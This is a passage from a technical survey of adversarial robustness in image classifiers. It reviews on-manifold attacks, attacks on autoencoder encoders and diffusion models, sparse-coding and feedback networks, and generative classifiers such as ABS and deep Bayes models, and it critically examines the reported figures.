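When a learned generator produces an altered image, it is unclear whether the image is still on the manifold and whether it has kept its label. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, removed both doubts by using a program to draw their images from codes. Each 60 by 60 image shows a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program can recompute the correct answer after any change to the code.

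A standard image network trained on 66 million curves reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Across nine budgets, the most effective attack on the codes reduced accuracy to 94.8%. A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%.

Larger code changes did not help the attacker, because they often produced a curve that was easier to classify. The errors the code attack found were closer to the true boundary than typical images, and many looked ambiguous to people. The network's ordinary mistakes were even closer to the boundary. A tiny change to the code could alter the correct answer for 53% of them, compared with 6% of all images.

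Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on curves with random noise added to every pixel, which thickens the manifold enough to contain small pixel perturbations. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This supports the view that the attack worked because it moved images away from the training data.

This experiment supports premise 2 better than the others here, but it needed an enormous amount of clean data. With about 33,000 training images, test accuracy was only 89.35%. The result also doesn't show that long codes are safe. Each curve's code has 1,200 numbers, but it describes a sum of smooth waves, and many different codes probably give nearly the same curve.

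Kindermans and Staats point out that the spheres and the class-specific generators both assume disconnected classes. There is then no true class boundary on the manifold, so we can't use these setups to tell whether the errors are difficult cases near a boundary. On the curves, most on-manifold errors seem to be difficult cases, although a few are obvious mistakes far from the boundary.

### Robust to pixel changes, fragile to code changes

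If fooling images mostly lie off the manifold, adversarial training on pixel changes may do little to reduce errors on images that lie on it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* by training networks against pixel attacks, attacks on a generator's codes, or both. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack.

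| Training | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, codes | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, codes | ImageNet, pixels | ImageNet, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% | 5.39% | 3.41% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Against pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% | 50.18% | 8.51% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Against code attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% | 3.21% | 26.66% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| Against both | 95.70% | 96.03% | 49.77% | 28.54% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

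Training against either attack helps little against the other. Training against both gives most of the benefit of each, so the two kinds of robustness seem compatible.

Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but the table doesn't support that in general. Against ordinary networks, the pixel attack did more damage on MNIST and slightly more on ImageNet. The comparison is also uneven, because the code budget doesn't limit the pixel change, and they acknowledge that the generated images are not close to the originals.

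Their second attack does limit the pixel change, and it allows changes only along chosen directions of CIFAR-10, ranked by how much the training images of the class vary along them. It reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12% when it used the 500 directions with the most variation, and to 22% when it used the 500 with the least. The attack therefore doesn't need to move images in unusual directions. But 216 directions already account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, so a 500-dimensional flat space is a loose approximation of the manifold. Adding a common pattern of variation to a particular photograph also may not produce another natural photograph.

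*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) gives further evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. It compares five classifiers on each of three image tasks. Classifiers that were more robust to code changes also tended to be more accurate on clean images, but robustness to code changes showed no such association with pixel robustness, which agrees with the claim about generalisation. Pixel robustness did affect how the attacks looked, since the smallest code change that fooled a pixel-robust classifier altered the image more, both in pixel distance and to the eye.

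### Changes too small to see

The most direct evidence against step 4 comes from Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10. For a quarter of the generated images, the in-range tolerance was at most 0.59% of the image length. For an image of length 28, that is an L2 distance of 0.17, a third of the usual budget and less than one brightness step per pixel value. A generator with a code of 100 numbers can thus produce two images that a person can't tell apart but a classifier labels differently.

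Some of those generated images may be ambiguous mixtures of two classes, where a change of label is excusable. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of them, because the estimated limit for any classifier was 10% of the image length, about 17 times the in-range figure of 0.59%, though this limit may be loose. Adversarial training raised the unrestricted figure tenfold, from 0.020% to 0.20%, but raised the in-range figure only to 0.83%.

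These measurements suggest that purification and a search guided by such a network's scores may both be vulnerable, because both rely on the network's output for images inside the range. A nearest-range classifier with well-separated classes would avoid this problem, since it would give both images of the pair the same label. The visible changes that Stutz and colleagues found are a problem mainly for search, where the images can move any distance as long as the network scores them incorrectly.

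Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of codes, z and z′, whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier. The triangle inequality gives the allowed distance: if a real image and its attacked version are within ε of each other, and each is within η of its projection, the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. If a classifier gave similar outputs to every pair of generated images within that distance, purification would be protected against any such attack, however badly its own search for codes went.

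They tried this on a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. They limited the L2 distance between the two faces in each pair to about 1.57, which is a typical difference of 3.6 brightness steps per pixel value. Of the pairs that came close enough to this limit, 57% got different labels. The differences were tiny but often meaningful, such as slightly wider eyes or a hint of facial hair, and the faces tended to combine male and female features.

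Unlike an ordinary attack, this search can choose both images, so it can select ambiguous faces. A classifier has to switch from one label to the other somewhere, and a good enough search will find that place, so the size of the change in the classifier's output is more informative than whether the label changes. After training on such pairs, the classifier was simply unsure about borderline faces. It still gave different labels to the two images in 22% of pairs, but the average divergence between its two outputs (a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ) fell from 2.47 to 0.08.

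Jalal and colleagues also added the pairs to ordinary adversarial training on MNIST. Starting from an adversarially trained network, they took one training step to reduce the differences on 50 pairs, then ran five passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this about ten times. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the method has the same min-max form as ordinary adversarial training, in which an attacker looks for the worst case and the classifier learns to withstand it. Here the attacker searches a generator's codes, which have far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels.

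On real test digits under a pixel attack with an L2 budget of 1.5, the original network had 89.93% accuracy, the best rival method tested had 91.88%, and the new network had 96.26%. At a budget of 2.5, the new network still had 95.21% accuracy, while the original network fell to 76.09% and the rival to 69.59%.

The gain suggests that in-range pairs can help against ordinary pixel attacks, in contrast to Xiao and colleagues' networks trained only against code attacks. But all of these figures come from one type of gradient attack. If accuracy barely falls when the budget grows by two thirds, the attack may be missing errors that exist, and raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 100 is a weak check on that. The method also needed careful tuning because, with too many generated pairs, the classifier could overfit to the generator's flaws and guess at random on real digits.

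## Does finding the latent code bring the weakness back?

The nearest-range guarantee assumes that the system finds the code that generates the image closest to the input. An encoder is the fast way to get a code, but it is itself a feed-forward map from thousands of pixel values to a few numbers. The alternative is to search over codes, which is slow and can stop at the wrong one.

### One pass or a search

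The difference is easiest to see with a linear generator, G(z) = Wz. The search for the closest image then has an exact solution, z = W⁺x, where W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ. The part of a perturbation orthogonal to the generator's range, δ_across, doesn't change this solution, because W⁺δ_across = 0.

Now suppose someone trains a linear encoder E on generated images until it recovers every code perfectly. This only requires EW = I, and many matrices satisfy it:

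E = W⁺ + N, for any N with NW = 0.

N has no effect on generated images, so training does not remove it, just as training leaves some weights of a linear classifier unconstrained. The encoder therefore remains vulnerable to changes that move an image off the generator's range.

In the earlier example, the 3,072 pixel values typically vary by 0.25 and each of the 20 numbers in the code typically varies by 1. If the generator stretches all code directions equally, a perturbation of L2 length 1.74 can move the search's solution by at most 0.56 in total. If N keeps the usual starting weights of size 1/√D, a perturbation within the same 8/255 limit can shift one of the encoder's 20 numbers alone by about 1.7. Training on noisy images or penalising large weights would shrink N.

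Searching for the latent code takes far more computation than using an encoder, which needs only a single pass. With ten classes, Alirezaei and Tasdizen's search takes 200 steps from each of ten starting codes for each class, or 20,000 gradient steps per image. An attack that repeats the search at each of its own 100 steps would need two million, which also makes the defence harder to test.

Real generators are nonlinear, so the distance between the generator's output and the input can have many local minima, and a gradient search may settle in a poor one. This causes the search error τ in the earlier guarantee. Even a perfect search can return a very different code after a tiny change to the input, if two distant codes fit almost equally well. But the smallest distance can't change by more than the length of the perturbation, so choosing the class by distance is safer than passing the code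 to a second classifier.

The search also compares each candidate's decoded image with the input, which an encoder doesn't do. Adding this check to an encoder takes little computation, since its code only has to be decoded once. If the encoder gives a picture of a 1 the code for a 0, the decoded image won't match the input, and the system can reject the input or start a search. That search should include random starting codes, because an attacker who controls the encoder's output also controls any starting point taken from it.

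### Attacks on encoders

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs) and VAE-GANs, which add a GAN discriminator to VAE training. They imagine a sender who compresses a picture of a kitten into a code and a receiver who decodes it. An attacker could slightly alter the kitten picture so that the receiver sees a request for money instead.

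Their most effective attack, the latent attack, works directly on the code. The attacker picks a target image, computes its code z_t, and searches for an altered input x\* that minimises

λ‖x − x\*‖ + ‖z_t − E(x\*)‖,

where E is the encoder. The first term keeps the change small, and the second moves the code towards the target's.

The table shows their results for VAE-GANs. To judge success, they encoded each reconstruction again and used a classifier to predict the digit from the resulting code. The success rates are averages over all 90 pairs of source and target digits.

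| Dataset | Pixel values | Code length | L2 length of change | Typical change per value | Read as the target digit | Read as any wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 50 | 2.96 | 27 brightness steps | 76% | 96% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2.80 | 13 brightness steps | 51% | 82% |
| CelebA | 12,288 | 2,048 | 9.78 | 22 brightness steps | no classes | no classes |

The CelebA results were judged by eye, and most reconstructions closely resembled the target face. The 82% for SVHN probably includes some ordinary mistakes. Another attack on SVHN almost never produced its target digit, but the classifier still output a wrong digit in 8% to 43% of cases, depending on the pair.

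The changes to the SVHN images are more than five times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. Kos and colleagues inspected twelve attacked SVHN images and found that two themselves looked like the target digit and two more could pass for either the original or the target. The experiment therefore doesn't show that encoders fail within the usual budgets. But the direction of the change clearly matters, because random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the MNIST reconstructions.

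As step 4 of the argument predicts, the decoder drew a clean 0 instead of reproducing the altered picture of a 1, because the encoder had given it the code for a 0. A limited range can therefore make an error harder to notice, since the output looks natural whether or not the code is right.

A second attack used the same target images but tried to match the target's reconstruction instead of its code. On SVHN, it produced about 5 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, compared with about 85 for the latent attack, so the encoder was much easier to attack directly than through the decoder's output.

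A third attack fooled a classifier that predicts the digit from the latent code. On MNIST it succeeded nearly every time, but the reconstructed image often didn't show the target digit, and was never read as a 4 when 4 was the target. A classifier on top of the code therefore adds its own weakness.

*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) proposes a defence based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores possible codes through many small random steps. Like a search, this is slower than a single pass.

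### Diffusion models with and without an encoder

Latent diffusion models use an encoder to edit an existing image, while pixel-space models work on the image directly. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) compared how well each kind edits images that an attacker has altered. Artists use such alterations to stop models from imitating their work.

The attack follows the gradient to increase the model's error at predicting the noise in the image. Xue and Chen measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is higher when they differ more.

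| Model | Uses an encoder | FID, clean images | FID at 4/255 | FID at 8/255 | FID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | yes | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | yes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | yes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | no | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | no | 186 | 187 | 188 | 187 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | no | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

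Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the encoder, citing earlier measurements in which a change to the image became up to ten times as large in the latent space. A pixel-space model instead receives the small change mixed with a lot of random noise, which it was trained to remove.

The models also differ in design and training data, so the fairest comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, which were both trained on ImageNet. At 8/255, the attack raised DiT's FID by 55 and Guided Diffusion's by 1. Most of the attacks were designed for latent models, which may partly explain why they failed on pixel-space models. But a workshop version, Xue and Chen's *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-Based Mimicry* (2024), reports that attacks adapted to pixel-space models also failed. These tests measure the quality of edited images, not whether a classifier labels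 them correctly.

Both papers suggest that the weak point is finding the code from the image rather than generating the image from the code. The diffusion result also complicates the case for short codes, because the robust models are the ones that don't compress the image. A compressed code may limit what the generator can produce, but the system still needs a reliable way to find that code.

### Sparse coding

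Some recognition networks build the comparison with the input into their own layers. Sparse coding, an old model of the visual cortex, represents an image s as a weighted sum of learned patterns, s ≈ Φa, and finds the weights a by minimising

½‖s − Φa‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |a_N|).

The first term measures the mismatch with the input, and the second favours explanations that use few patterns. Each image uses only a few patterns, but N can exceed the number of pixels, so the generator's range as a whole is not low-dimensional.

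In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) compute the weights with a network that settles over many steps:

1. Each unit receives input in proportion to how well its pattern matches the image.
2. Units whose activity passes a threshold suppress other units with overlapping patterns.
3. The network repeats this until the activities settle.

An ordinary unit's response stays the same when an attacker changes the image at right angles to the unit's pattern. In the sparse network, such a change usually activates competing units, which weaken the response. An attacker who wants to raise a unit's activity therefore has to make the image look more like the unit's pattern. On MNIST, attacked digits resembled the target class more with the sparse network than with an ordinary first layer.

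Paiton and colleagues tested networks with and without a sparse first layer on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They matched the networks for number of trained weights, accuracy and calibration of confidence. A gradient attack with no size limit changed each of 10,000 test images until the network gave a chosen wrong class 90% confidence. In all but one comparison, fooling the sparse network required a larger change to the image. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers.

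The matching makes this a careful comparison, but the attack is only moderately strong. If the gradient through the settling process gives a poor search direction, the attack may use a larger perturbation than necessary and make the network look more robust than it is.

*Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim, Rego and colleagues, 2020) puts a simulated retina and a sparse-coding model of the visual cortex in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. The retina turns the image into noisy spikes and sharpens its edges. In the full version, reconstructions from higher layers of the cortex model also influence the lower layers. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images.

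| Processing before the classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Retina | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina, sparse coding and top-down feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the retina, which contains no generator. Sparse coding adds 5.2 percentage points, and top-down feedback adds 0.3, or three images in 1,000. Kim and colleagues also aimed the attack at ResNet-50 alone, so it was not adaptive. These figures don't support the paper's claim that its encoding is "inherently immune to adversarial examples".

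### Networks with generative feedback

CNN-F, from *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* by Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), runs a classifier forwards and a generator backwards in a loop:

1. A forward pass produces class scores and records which units were active.
2. The feedback path uses the scores and this record to generate the features that the network should have seen.
3. The network moves its actual features part of the way towards the generated ones.
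4. It classifies the result and repeats the loop.

CNN-F resisted gradient attacks better than an ordinary network when both were trained only on clean Fashion-MNIST images. A more demanding test compared the two after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the lowest accuracy under any attack was 42.3% for the ordinary network and 48.9% for CNN-F, while accuracy on clean images was about 79% for both. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the lowest accuracy was 77.1% for the ordinary network and 79.6% for CNN-F.

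Huang and colleagues attacked CNN-F with iterated gradient attacks, with a method that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and with images made to fool the ordinary network. One result suggests that the gradient attacks were weaker than they could have been. When CNN-F averaged its scores over the loop, an attack on the first forward pass reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 48.7%, but an attack through the whole loop only reduced it to 55.0%. An attacker who can use the whole loop should do at least as well as one who ignores most of it. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the depth of the loop and to operations that have no exact gradient, so a better attack might lower the accuracy further.

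The design also leaves part of the encoder unprotected. On CIFAR-10, the feedback generates the features from the network's first few blocks, not the pixels. If an attacker can make those blocks produce truck features for an image of a frog, the loop compares its generated features with the truck features and detects no mismatch.

Predictive coding is a related idea from neuroscience, in which each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added this process to two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They trained feedback connections to reconstruct each layer from the one above, using clean images. At each time step, a layer's new activity is

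The layer's next activity is 0.8 × (input from below) + 0.1 × (prediction from above) + 0.1 × (current activity) − 0.01 × (gradient of the error in predicting the layer below).

Choksi and colleagues used these weights by default but tuned them for some tests. When images had random noise added, the reconstructions moved closer to the clean image over time. The adversarial tests used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly at every time step. On average, iterated gradient attacks towards a chosen wrong class succeeded less often as the process ran longer, but in a few cases they succeeded more often. An attack that needs only the network's decisions gave a similar result on 100 images. Choksi and colleagues say that the networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses".

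In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) tested the parts of this process separately in a small CIFAR-10 network run for ten time steps. They measured the median change that iterated gradient attacks needed to fool the network. Predictions from higher layers increased the change needed. Error correction alone did not, and adding it to the predictions slightly reduced the change needed.

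This result casts some doubt on the idea that checking an explanation against the input protects a network, because the error-correction term does that checking. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors emphasise the attacker's change, which the feedback never learned to handle. The predictions may also have helped simply because the attacker's change had less influence. In one of the feedback networks, the input from below had only a third of the weight it had in the feed-forward network.

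*Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) controlled for more of the alternative explanations by training several copies of small recurrent networks with and without top-down feedback, all with the same number of learnable parameters. Feedback helped most when training also included dropout, which randomly silences units. Without dropout, the networks with feedback were less robust to random noise than those without it. The only adversarial test was the single-step fast gradient sign method. Because the feedback was trained to improve classification rather than to reconstruct anything, the gain is evidence about feedback in general, not about generators.

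### Gains under stronger attacks

The designers of these networks ran all the tests themselves, and no test of generative feedback used AutoAttack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many models that had seemed robust did much worse once AutoAttack became available. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found two training setups that improved accuracy under simpler gradient attacks but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. The mostly modest gains from generative feedback could also shrink under AutoAttack.

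The most impressive result of this kind now comes from a network without a generator. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull their neighbours into consistent states. They first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 76.6% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients over 20 random runs. Without the predictive training, it reached 65.0%.

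This figure isn't directly comparable with the best adversarially trained model's 75.28%, which was measured with the standard AutoAttack. The oscillators start in random states, which makes the gradient harder to follow, and increasing their dimension from two to four sharply lowered robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues checked for misleading gradients with several other attacks, but an attack tailored to the oscillators would be a stronger test. If the result holds up, settling over time can make a network robust even if it generates nothing, and the earlier networks' gains may not come from their generators.

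### What the results say about human vision

Many of these designs start from the observation that people are hard to fool and that the brain has many feedback connections. The most direct human evidence comes from an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, described by Kim and colleagues, in which altered images misled people who saw them only briefly but not people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the extra robustness may come from top-down or lateral connections, which take time to act.

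More time also lets people move their eyes and gather more evidence, so the experiment doesn't isolate feedback. It also doesn't distinguish top-down connections, which could carry a generator's predictions, from lateral ones within a layer. Results from models don't resolve this either. Sparse coding uses lateral competition, and Kim and colleagues gained almost nothing from top-down feedback. Greco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lateral connections contributed more than top-down ones, both to recognition and to the match with brain recordings.

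Feedback can make an artificial classifier somewhat harder to fool, as these networks show, so it is a plausible contributor to human robustness. This doesn't show that the brain recognises objects by finding a generator's code.

Human robustness is also hard to measure. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answers with respect to the pixels, so experimenters have to use images designed to fool networks. An attack designed for one network is much weaker against another. CNN-F, for example, labelled about 66% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack targeted an ordinary network, but only 49% when it targeted CNN-F itself. A comparison therefore probably exaggerates the human advantage if it tests people on images designed to fool networks, but tests each network on images designed to fool that network.

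## Are classifiers built from generative models harder to fool?

The networks with generative feedback still take their labels from a feed-forward classifier. A generative classifier instead fits a model to the images of each class and picks the class whose model best explains the input.

### Bayes' rule with two classes

Bayes' rule turns the fitted models into probabilities for the labels:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x).

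The likelihood p(x|y) is how probable the image x is among images of class y, and p(y) is the share of all images that belong to that class. The overall probability p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class the classifier chooses.

Suppose frogs and trucks each have a generator, and real images differ from generated ones by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value. An exact likelihood would average over all codes. Keeping only the best-fitting code gives the approximation

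log p(x|y) ≈ −d²/(2σ²) + constant,

where d is the L2 distance from x to the nearest image that the generator for class y can produce. For simplicity, let σ = 1, and take an image that is 3 away from the nearest frog and 4 away from the nearest truck. Without the constant, the log-likelihoods are −4.5 and −8. The difference of 3.5 makes the image e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable among frogs as among trucks. If the two classes are equally common, the probability of "frog" is 97%. If trucks are nine times as common as frogs, it falls to 79%.

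When the classes are equally common, the rule always picks the class with the smaller distance, so the guarantee for the nearest-range classifier applies. Here the distance to the frog class's range is 1 less than the distance to the other class's range, so no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the label.

But Bayes' rule only compares the classes with each other. An image that is 30 away from the frogs and 31 away from the trucks resembles neither, yet its log-likelihoods under the two classes differ by 30.5, so the classifier gives "frog" a probability of almost 1. A generative classifier can guard against this by rejecting images with a very low p(x), which an ordinary classifier can't do because it doesn't estimate p(x).

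### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It works as follows:

1. Each of the ten digits has its own variational autoencoder, with a code of eight numbers.
2. For a new image, the system tries 10,000 random codes per digit and keeps the best one for each.
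3. It improves each of these codes with 20 gradient steps.
4. It scores each digit by how well the decoded image matches the input, minus a penalty for an improbable code. This score is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.
5. The digit with the highest score wins.

The encoders are needed only for training. At test time, Schott and colleagues replaced them with a search because an encoder can itself be attacked.

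They also tested Binary ABS, a version that first rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1. The table compares both versions with four other classifiers, including an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues. The L0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes. Each cell gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, followed by the accuracy against perturbations within the size limit.

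| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2, budget 1.5 | L-infinity, budget 0.3 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
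| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

ABS is the most robust against L2 attacks but keeps only 8% accuracy against L-infinity attacks. This fits the earlier point that a nearest-range classifier must measure distance in the norm that limits the attacker. ABS compares images by squared distance, and changing all 784 values by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget. Binary ABS does much better against L-infinity attacks, but rounding alone raises the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of the gain probably comes from rounding rather than from the generators.

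Because ABS searches for codes, exact gradients through it can't be computed by the usual method. Schott and colleagues instead estimated gradients numerically, transferred attacks from an ordinary network, and used attacks that need only the predicted label. They also designed an attack for ABS that finds the best-fitting wrong digit and moves the image towards that digit's reconstruction, 1% of the way at a time, until the label changes. They acknowledge that the lack of exact gradients might still give ABS an unfair advantage.

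Using many attacks greatly changed the measured robustness. Madry and colleagues had reported a median L2 tolerance above 5 for their network, but the Boundary Attack, which needs only predicted labels, lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Schott and colleagues also report that many of the images that fooled ABS looked like something between the original digit and the new one. They judged this themselves rather than running an experiment with other people. If they are right, some of the errors are excusable.

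### Deep Bayes classifiers

ABS compares 100,000 candidate images with each input. Li and colleagues made their "deep Bayes" classifiers faster by using an encoder at test time to propose ten codes per class. The encoder brings back a feed-forward step of the kind that Kos and colleagues attacked.

They compared seven models that differ in how the image, the code and the label depend on each other:

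| Model | Order of dependence |
|---|---|
| GFZ | code first, then the label from the code, then the image from both |
| GFY | label first, then the code from the label, then the image from both |
| GBZ | code first, then the label and the image separately from the code |
| GBY | label first, then the code from the label, then the image from the code alone |
| DFZ | code first, then the image from the code, then the label from both |
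| DFX | image first, then the code from the image, then the label from both |
| DBX | image first, then the code from the image, then the label from the code alone |

G stands for generative, D for discriminative, and B for bottleneck, where the code is the only link between the image and the label.

Li and colleagues tested generative and discriminative classifiers on MNIST and on telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The generative models were generally more robust, but large perturbations still fooled them easily. On MNIST, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, the stronger of two iterated gradient attacks reduced the four generative models' accuracy to between 1.5% and 7.7%. On the aeroplanes and frogs, with a limit of 0.1, more than three times the usual one, the same attack reduced GBZ's accuracy to 38% and that of the other three to between 14% and 16%. GBZ was also less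 accurate on unperturbed aeroplanes and frogs, at 89% compared with 96% for DBX.

Attacks that didn't use the models' exact gradients did worse than those that did, which suggests the gradients were not misleading. But the main attacks ignored the random choice of codes. An attack that accounted for it reduced GBZ's accuracy on MNIST from 57.4% to 35.5% at a budget of 0.2.

The models can also reject an image if its probability p(x), or its joint probability with the predicted label, is too low. Li and colleagues designed an attack on the classifier and this detector together. They conclude that it can't break both, because the more often an attack evades the detector, the less often it fools the classifier.

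Li and colleagues' figures are less reassuring. In one setting on MNIST, the attack fooled GBZ on 28.8% of the digits and the detector caught only 22.4% of those errors, so about 22% of all digits were mislabelled without being flagged. On the aeroplanes and frogs, GBY mislabelled about 70% of the images and the detector caught about 1% of the successful attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that the attacker found a "hole" in the model's density near its manifold, and that the learned manifold may not match the real one well. That would be a failure of premise 3.

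On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore trained generative classifiers on the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary network. These combined models labelled around 90% of clean images correctly and resisted L-infinity attacks better than VGG16 alone. But their generators model VGG16's features, not the pixels, so an attacker can still attack the feed-forward layers that compute those features.

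### Agreement with people

Like Schott and colleagues, Li and colleagues looked at the digits that fooled their generative models and judged many of them ambiguous. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) instead asked people to judge images on which two models disagree.

To make an image that two models classify differently, the method starts from random noise and changes it until model A classifies it with high confidence as a 7 and not a 3, while model B does the opposite. At least one of the models must be wrong. The method has no perturbation budget and needs no correct label in advance.

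In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could give several digits a high rating or none. Golan and colleagues then correlated the ratings with the outputs of nine models, and ABS matched people best. In images made by pairing ABS with a discriminative model, people usually saw the digit that matched ABS's classification.

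Splitting an ordinary classifier into ten separate networks, one for each digit as in ABS, did not make its classifications match people's any better, so having separate networks probably does not explain ABS's lead.

The second experiment had two runs, each with 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones from CIFAR-10, and 60 people took part in total. ABS doesn't scale to these photographs, so Golan and colleagues tested the Joint Energy Model (JEM), a classifier also trained to give real images a high likelihood. A version that adjusts its input for 20 steps before classifying matched people's judgments best overall. On the controversial images alone, its lead over two adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant.

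In both experiments, the average rating of the other participants predicted a person's answers better than any model did. On ordinary images alone, some discriminative models matched people better than ABS or JEM. The results suggest that modelling the distribution of images makes a classifier's errors more like human judgements, especially far from the training data, but the experiments don't measure resistance to small perturbations.

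### Likelihood spent on irrelevant detail

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why generative classifiers struggle with photographs. A model of images and labels learns by minimising

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the image, and the second is the number needed to describe the label once the image is known. A model that ignores the image and gives ten classes equal probability needs only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the label. Their basic CIFAR-10 model needs about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or roughly 10,700 bits per image. Learning everything about the label would reduce the total by about 0.03%, and a slightly better model of grass or sky can save more.

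The basic model reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Giving the label more weight in training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

The same imbalance makes wrong labels hard to detect. A likelihood gap of about 20 bits between classes gives a ten-class model 99.999% confidence in a label. The total likelihood varies by much more than that from one image to the next, so an image of a frog labelled "truck" doesn't stand out as improbable.

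Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier and a likelihood detector together. They adapted the Boundary Attack to start from a real image of another class and move towards the target image while staying above the detector's threshold. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.13, about a quarter of the usual one, was enough to fool both the classifier and the detector on every image, even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of clean test images. On MNIST, the attack never succeeded with a budget of 1.5.

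To see why, they blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends quickly became improbable, and only 0.5% of the pairs had a path that stayed above the threshold. On CIFAR-10, every path stayed above it, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs. An attacker can therefore move between CIFAR-10 classes without crossing a region to which the model assigns low probability.

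They also placed MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to classify (98% accuracy), but most of the detail in each image was now irrelevant to the label. Blends of these images were as probable as blends of photographs. This is good evidence that irrelevant detail causes the problem, although the test used blending rather than adversarial attacks.

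Even a nearly perfect likelihood does not guarantee that a classifier is hard to fool. In a constructed example, almost all images of class 0 lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01, and a tiny share lie in the space the shell encloses. Class 1 lies mostly far away, but a far smaller share of its images lie in that enclosed space, so the correct label there is 0.

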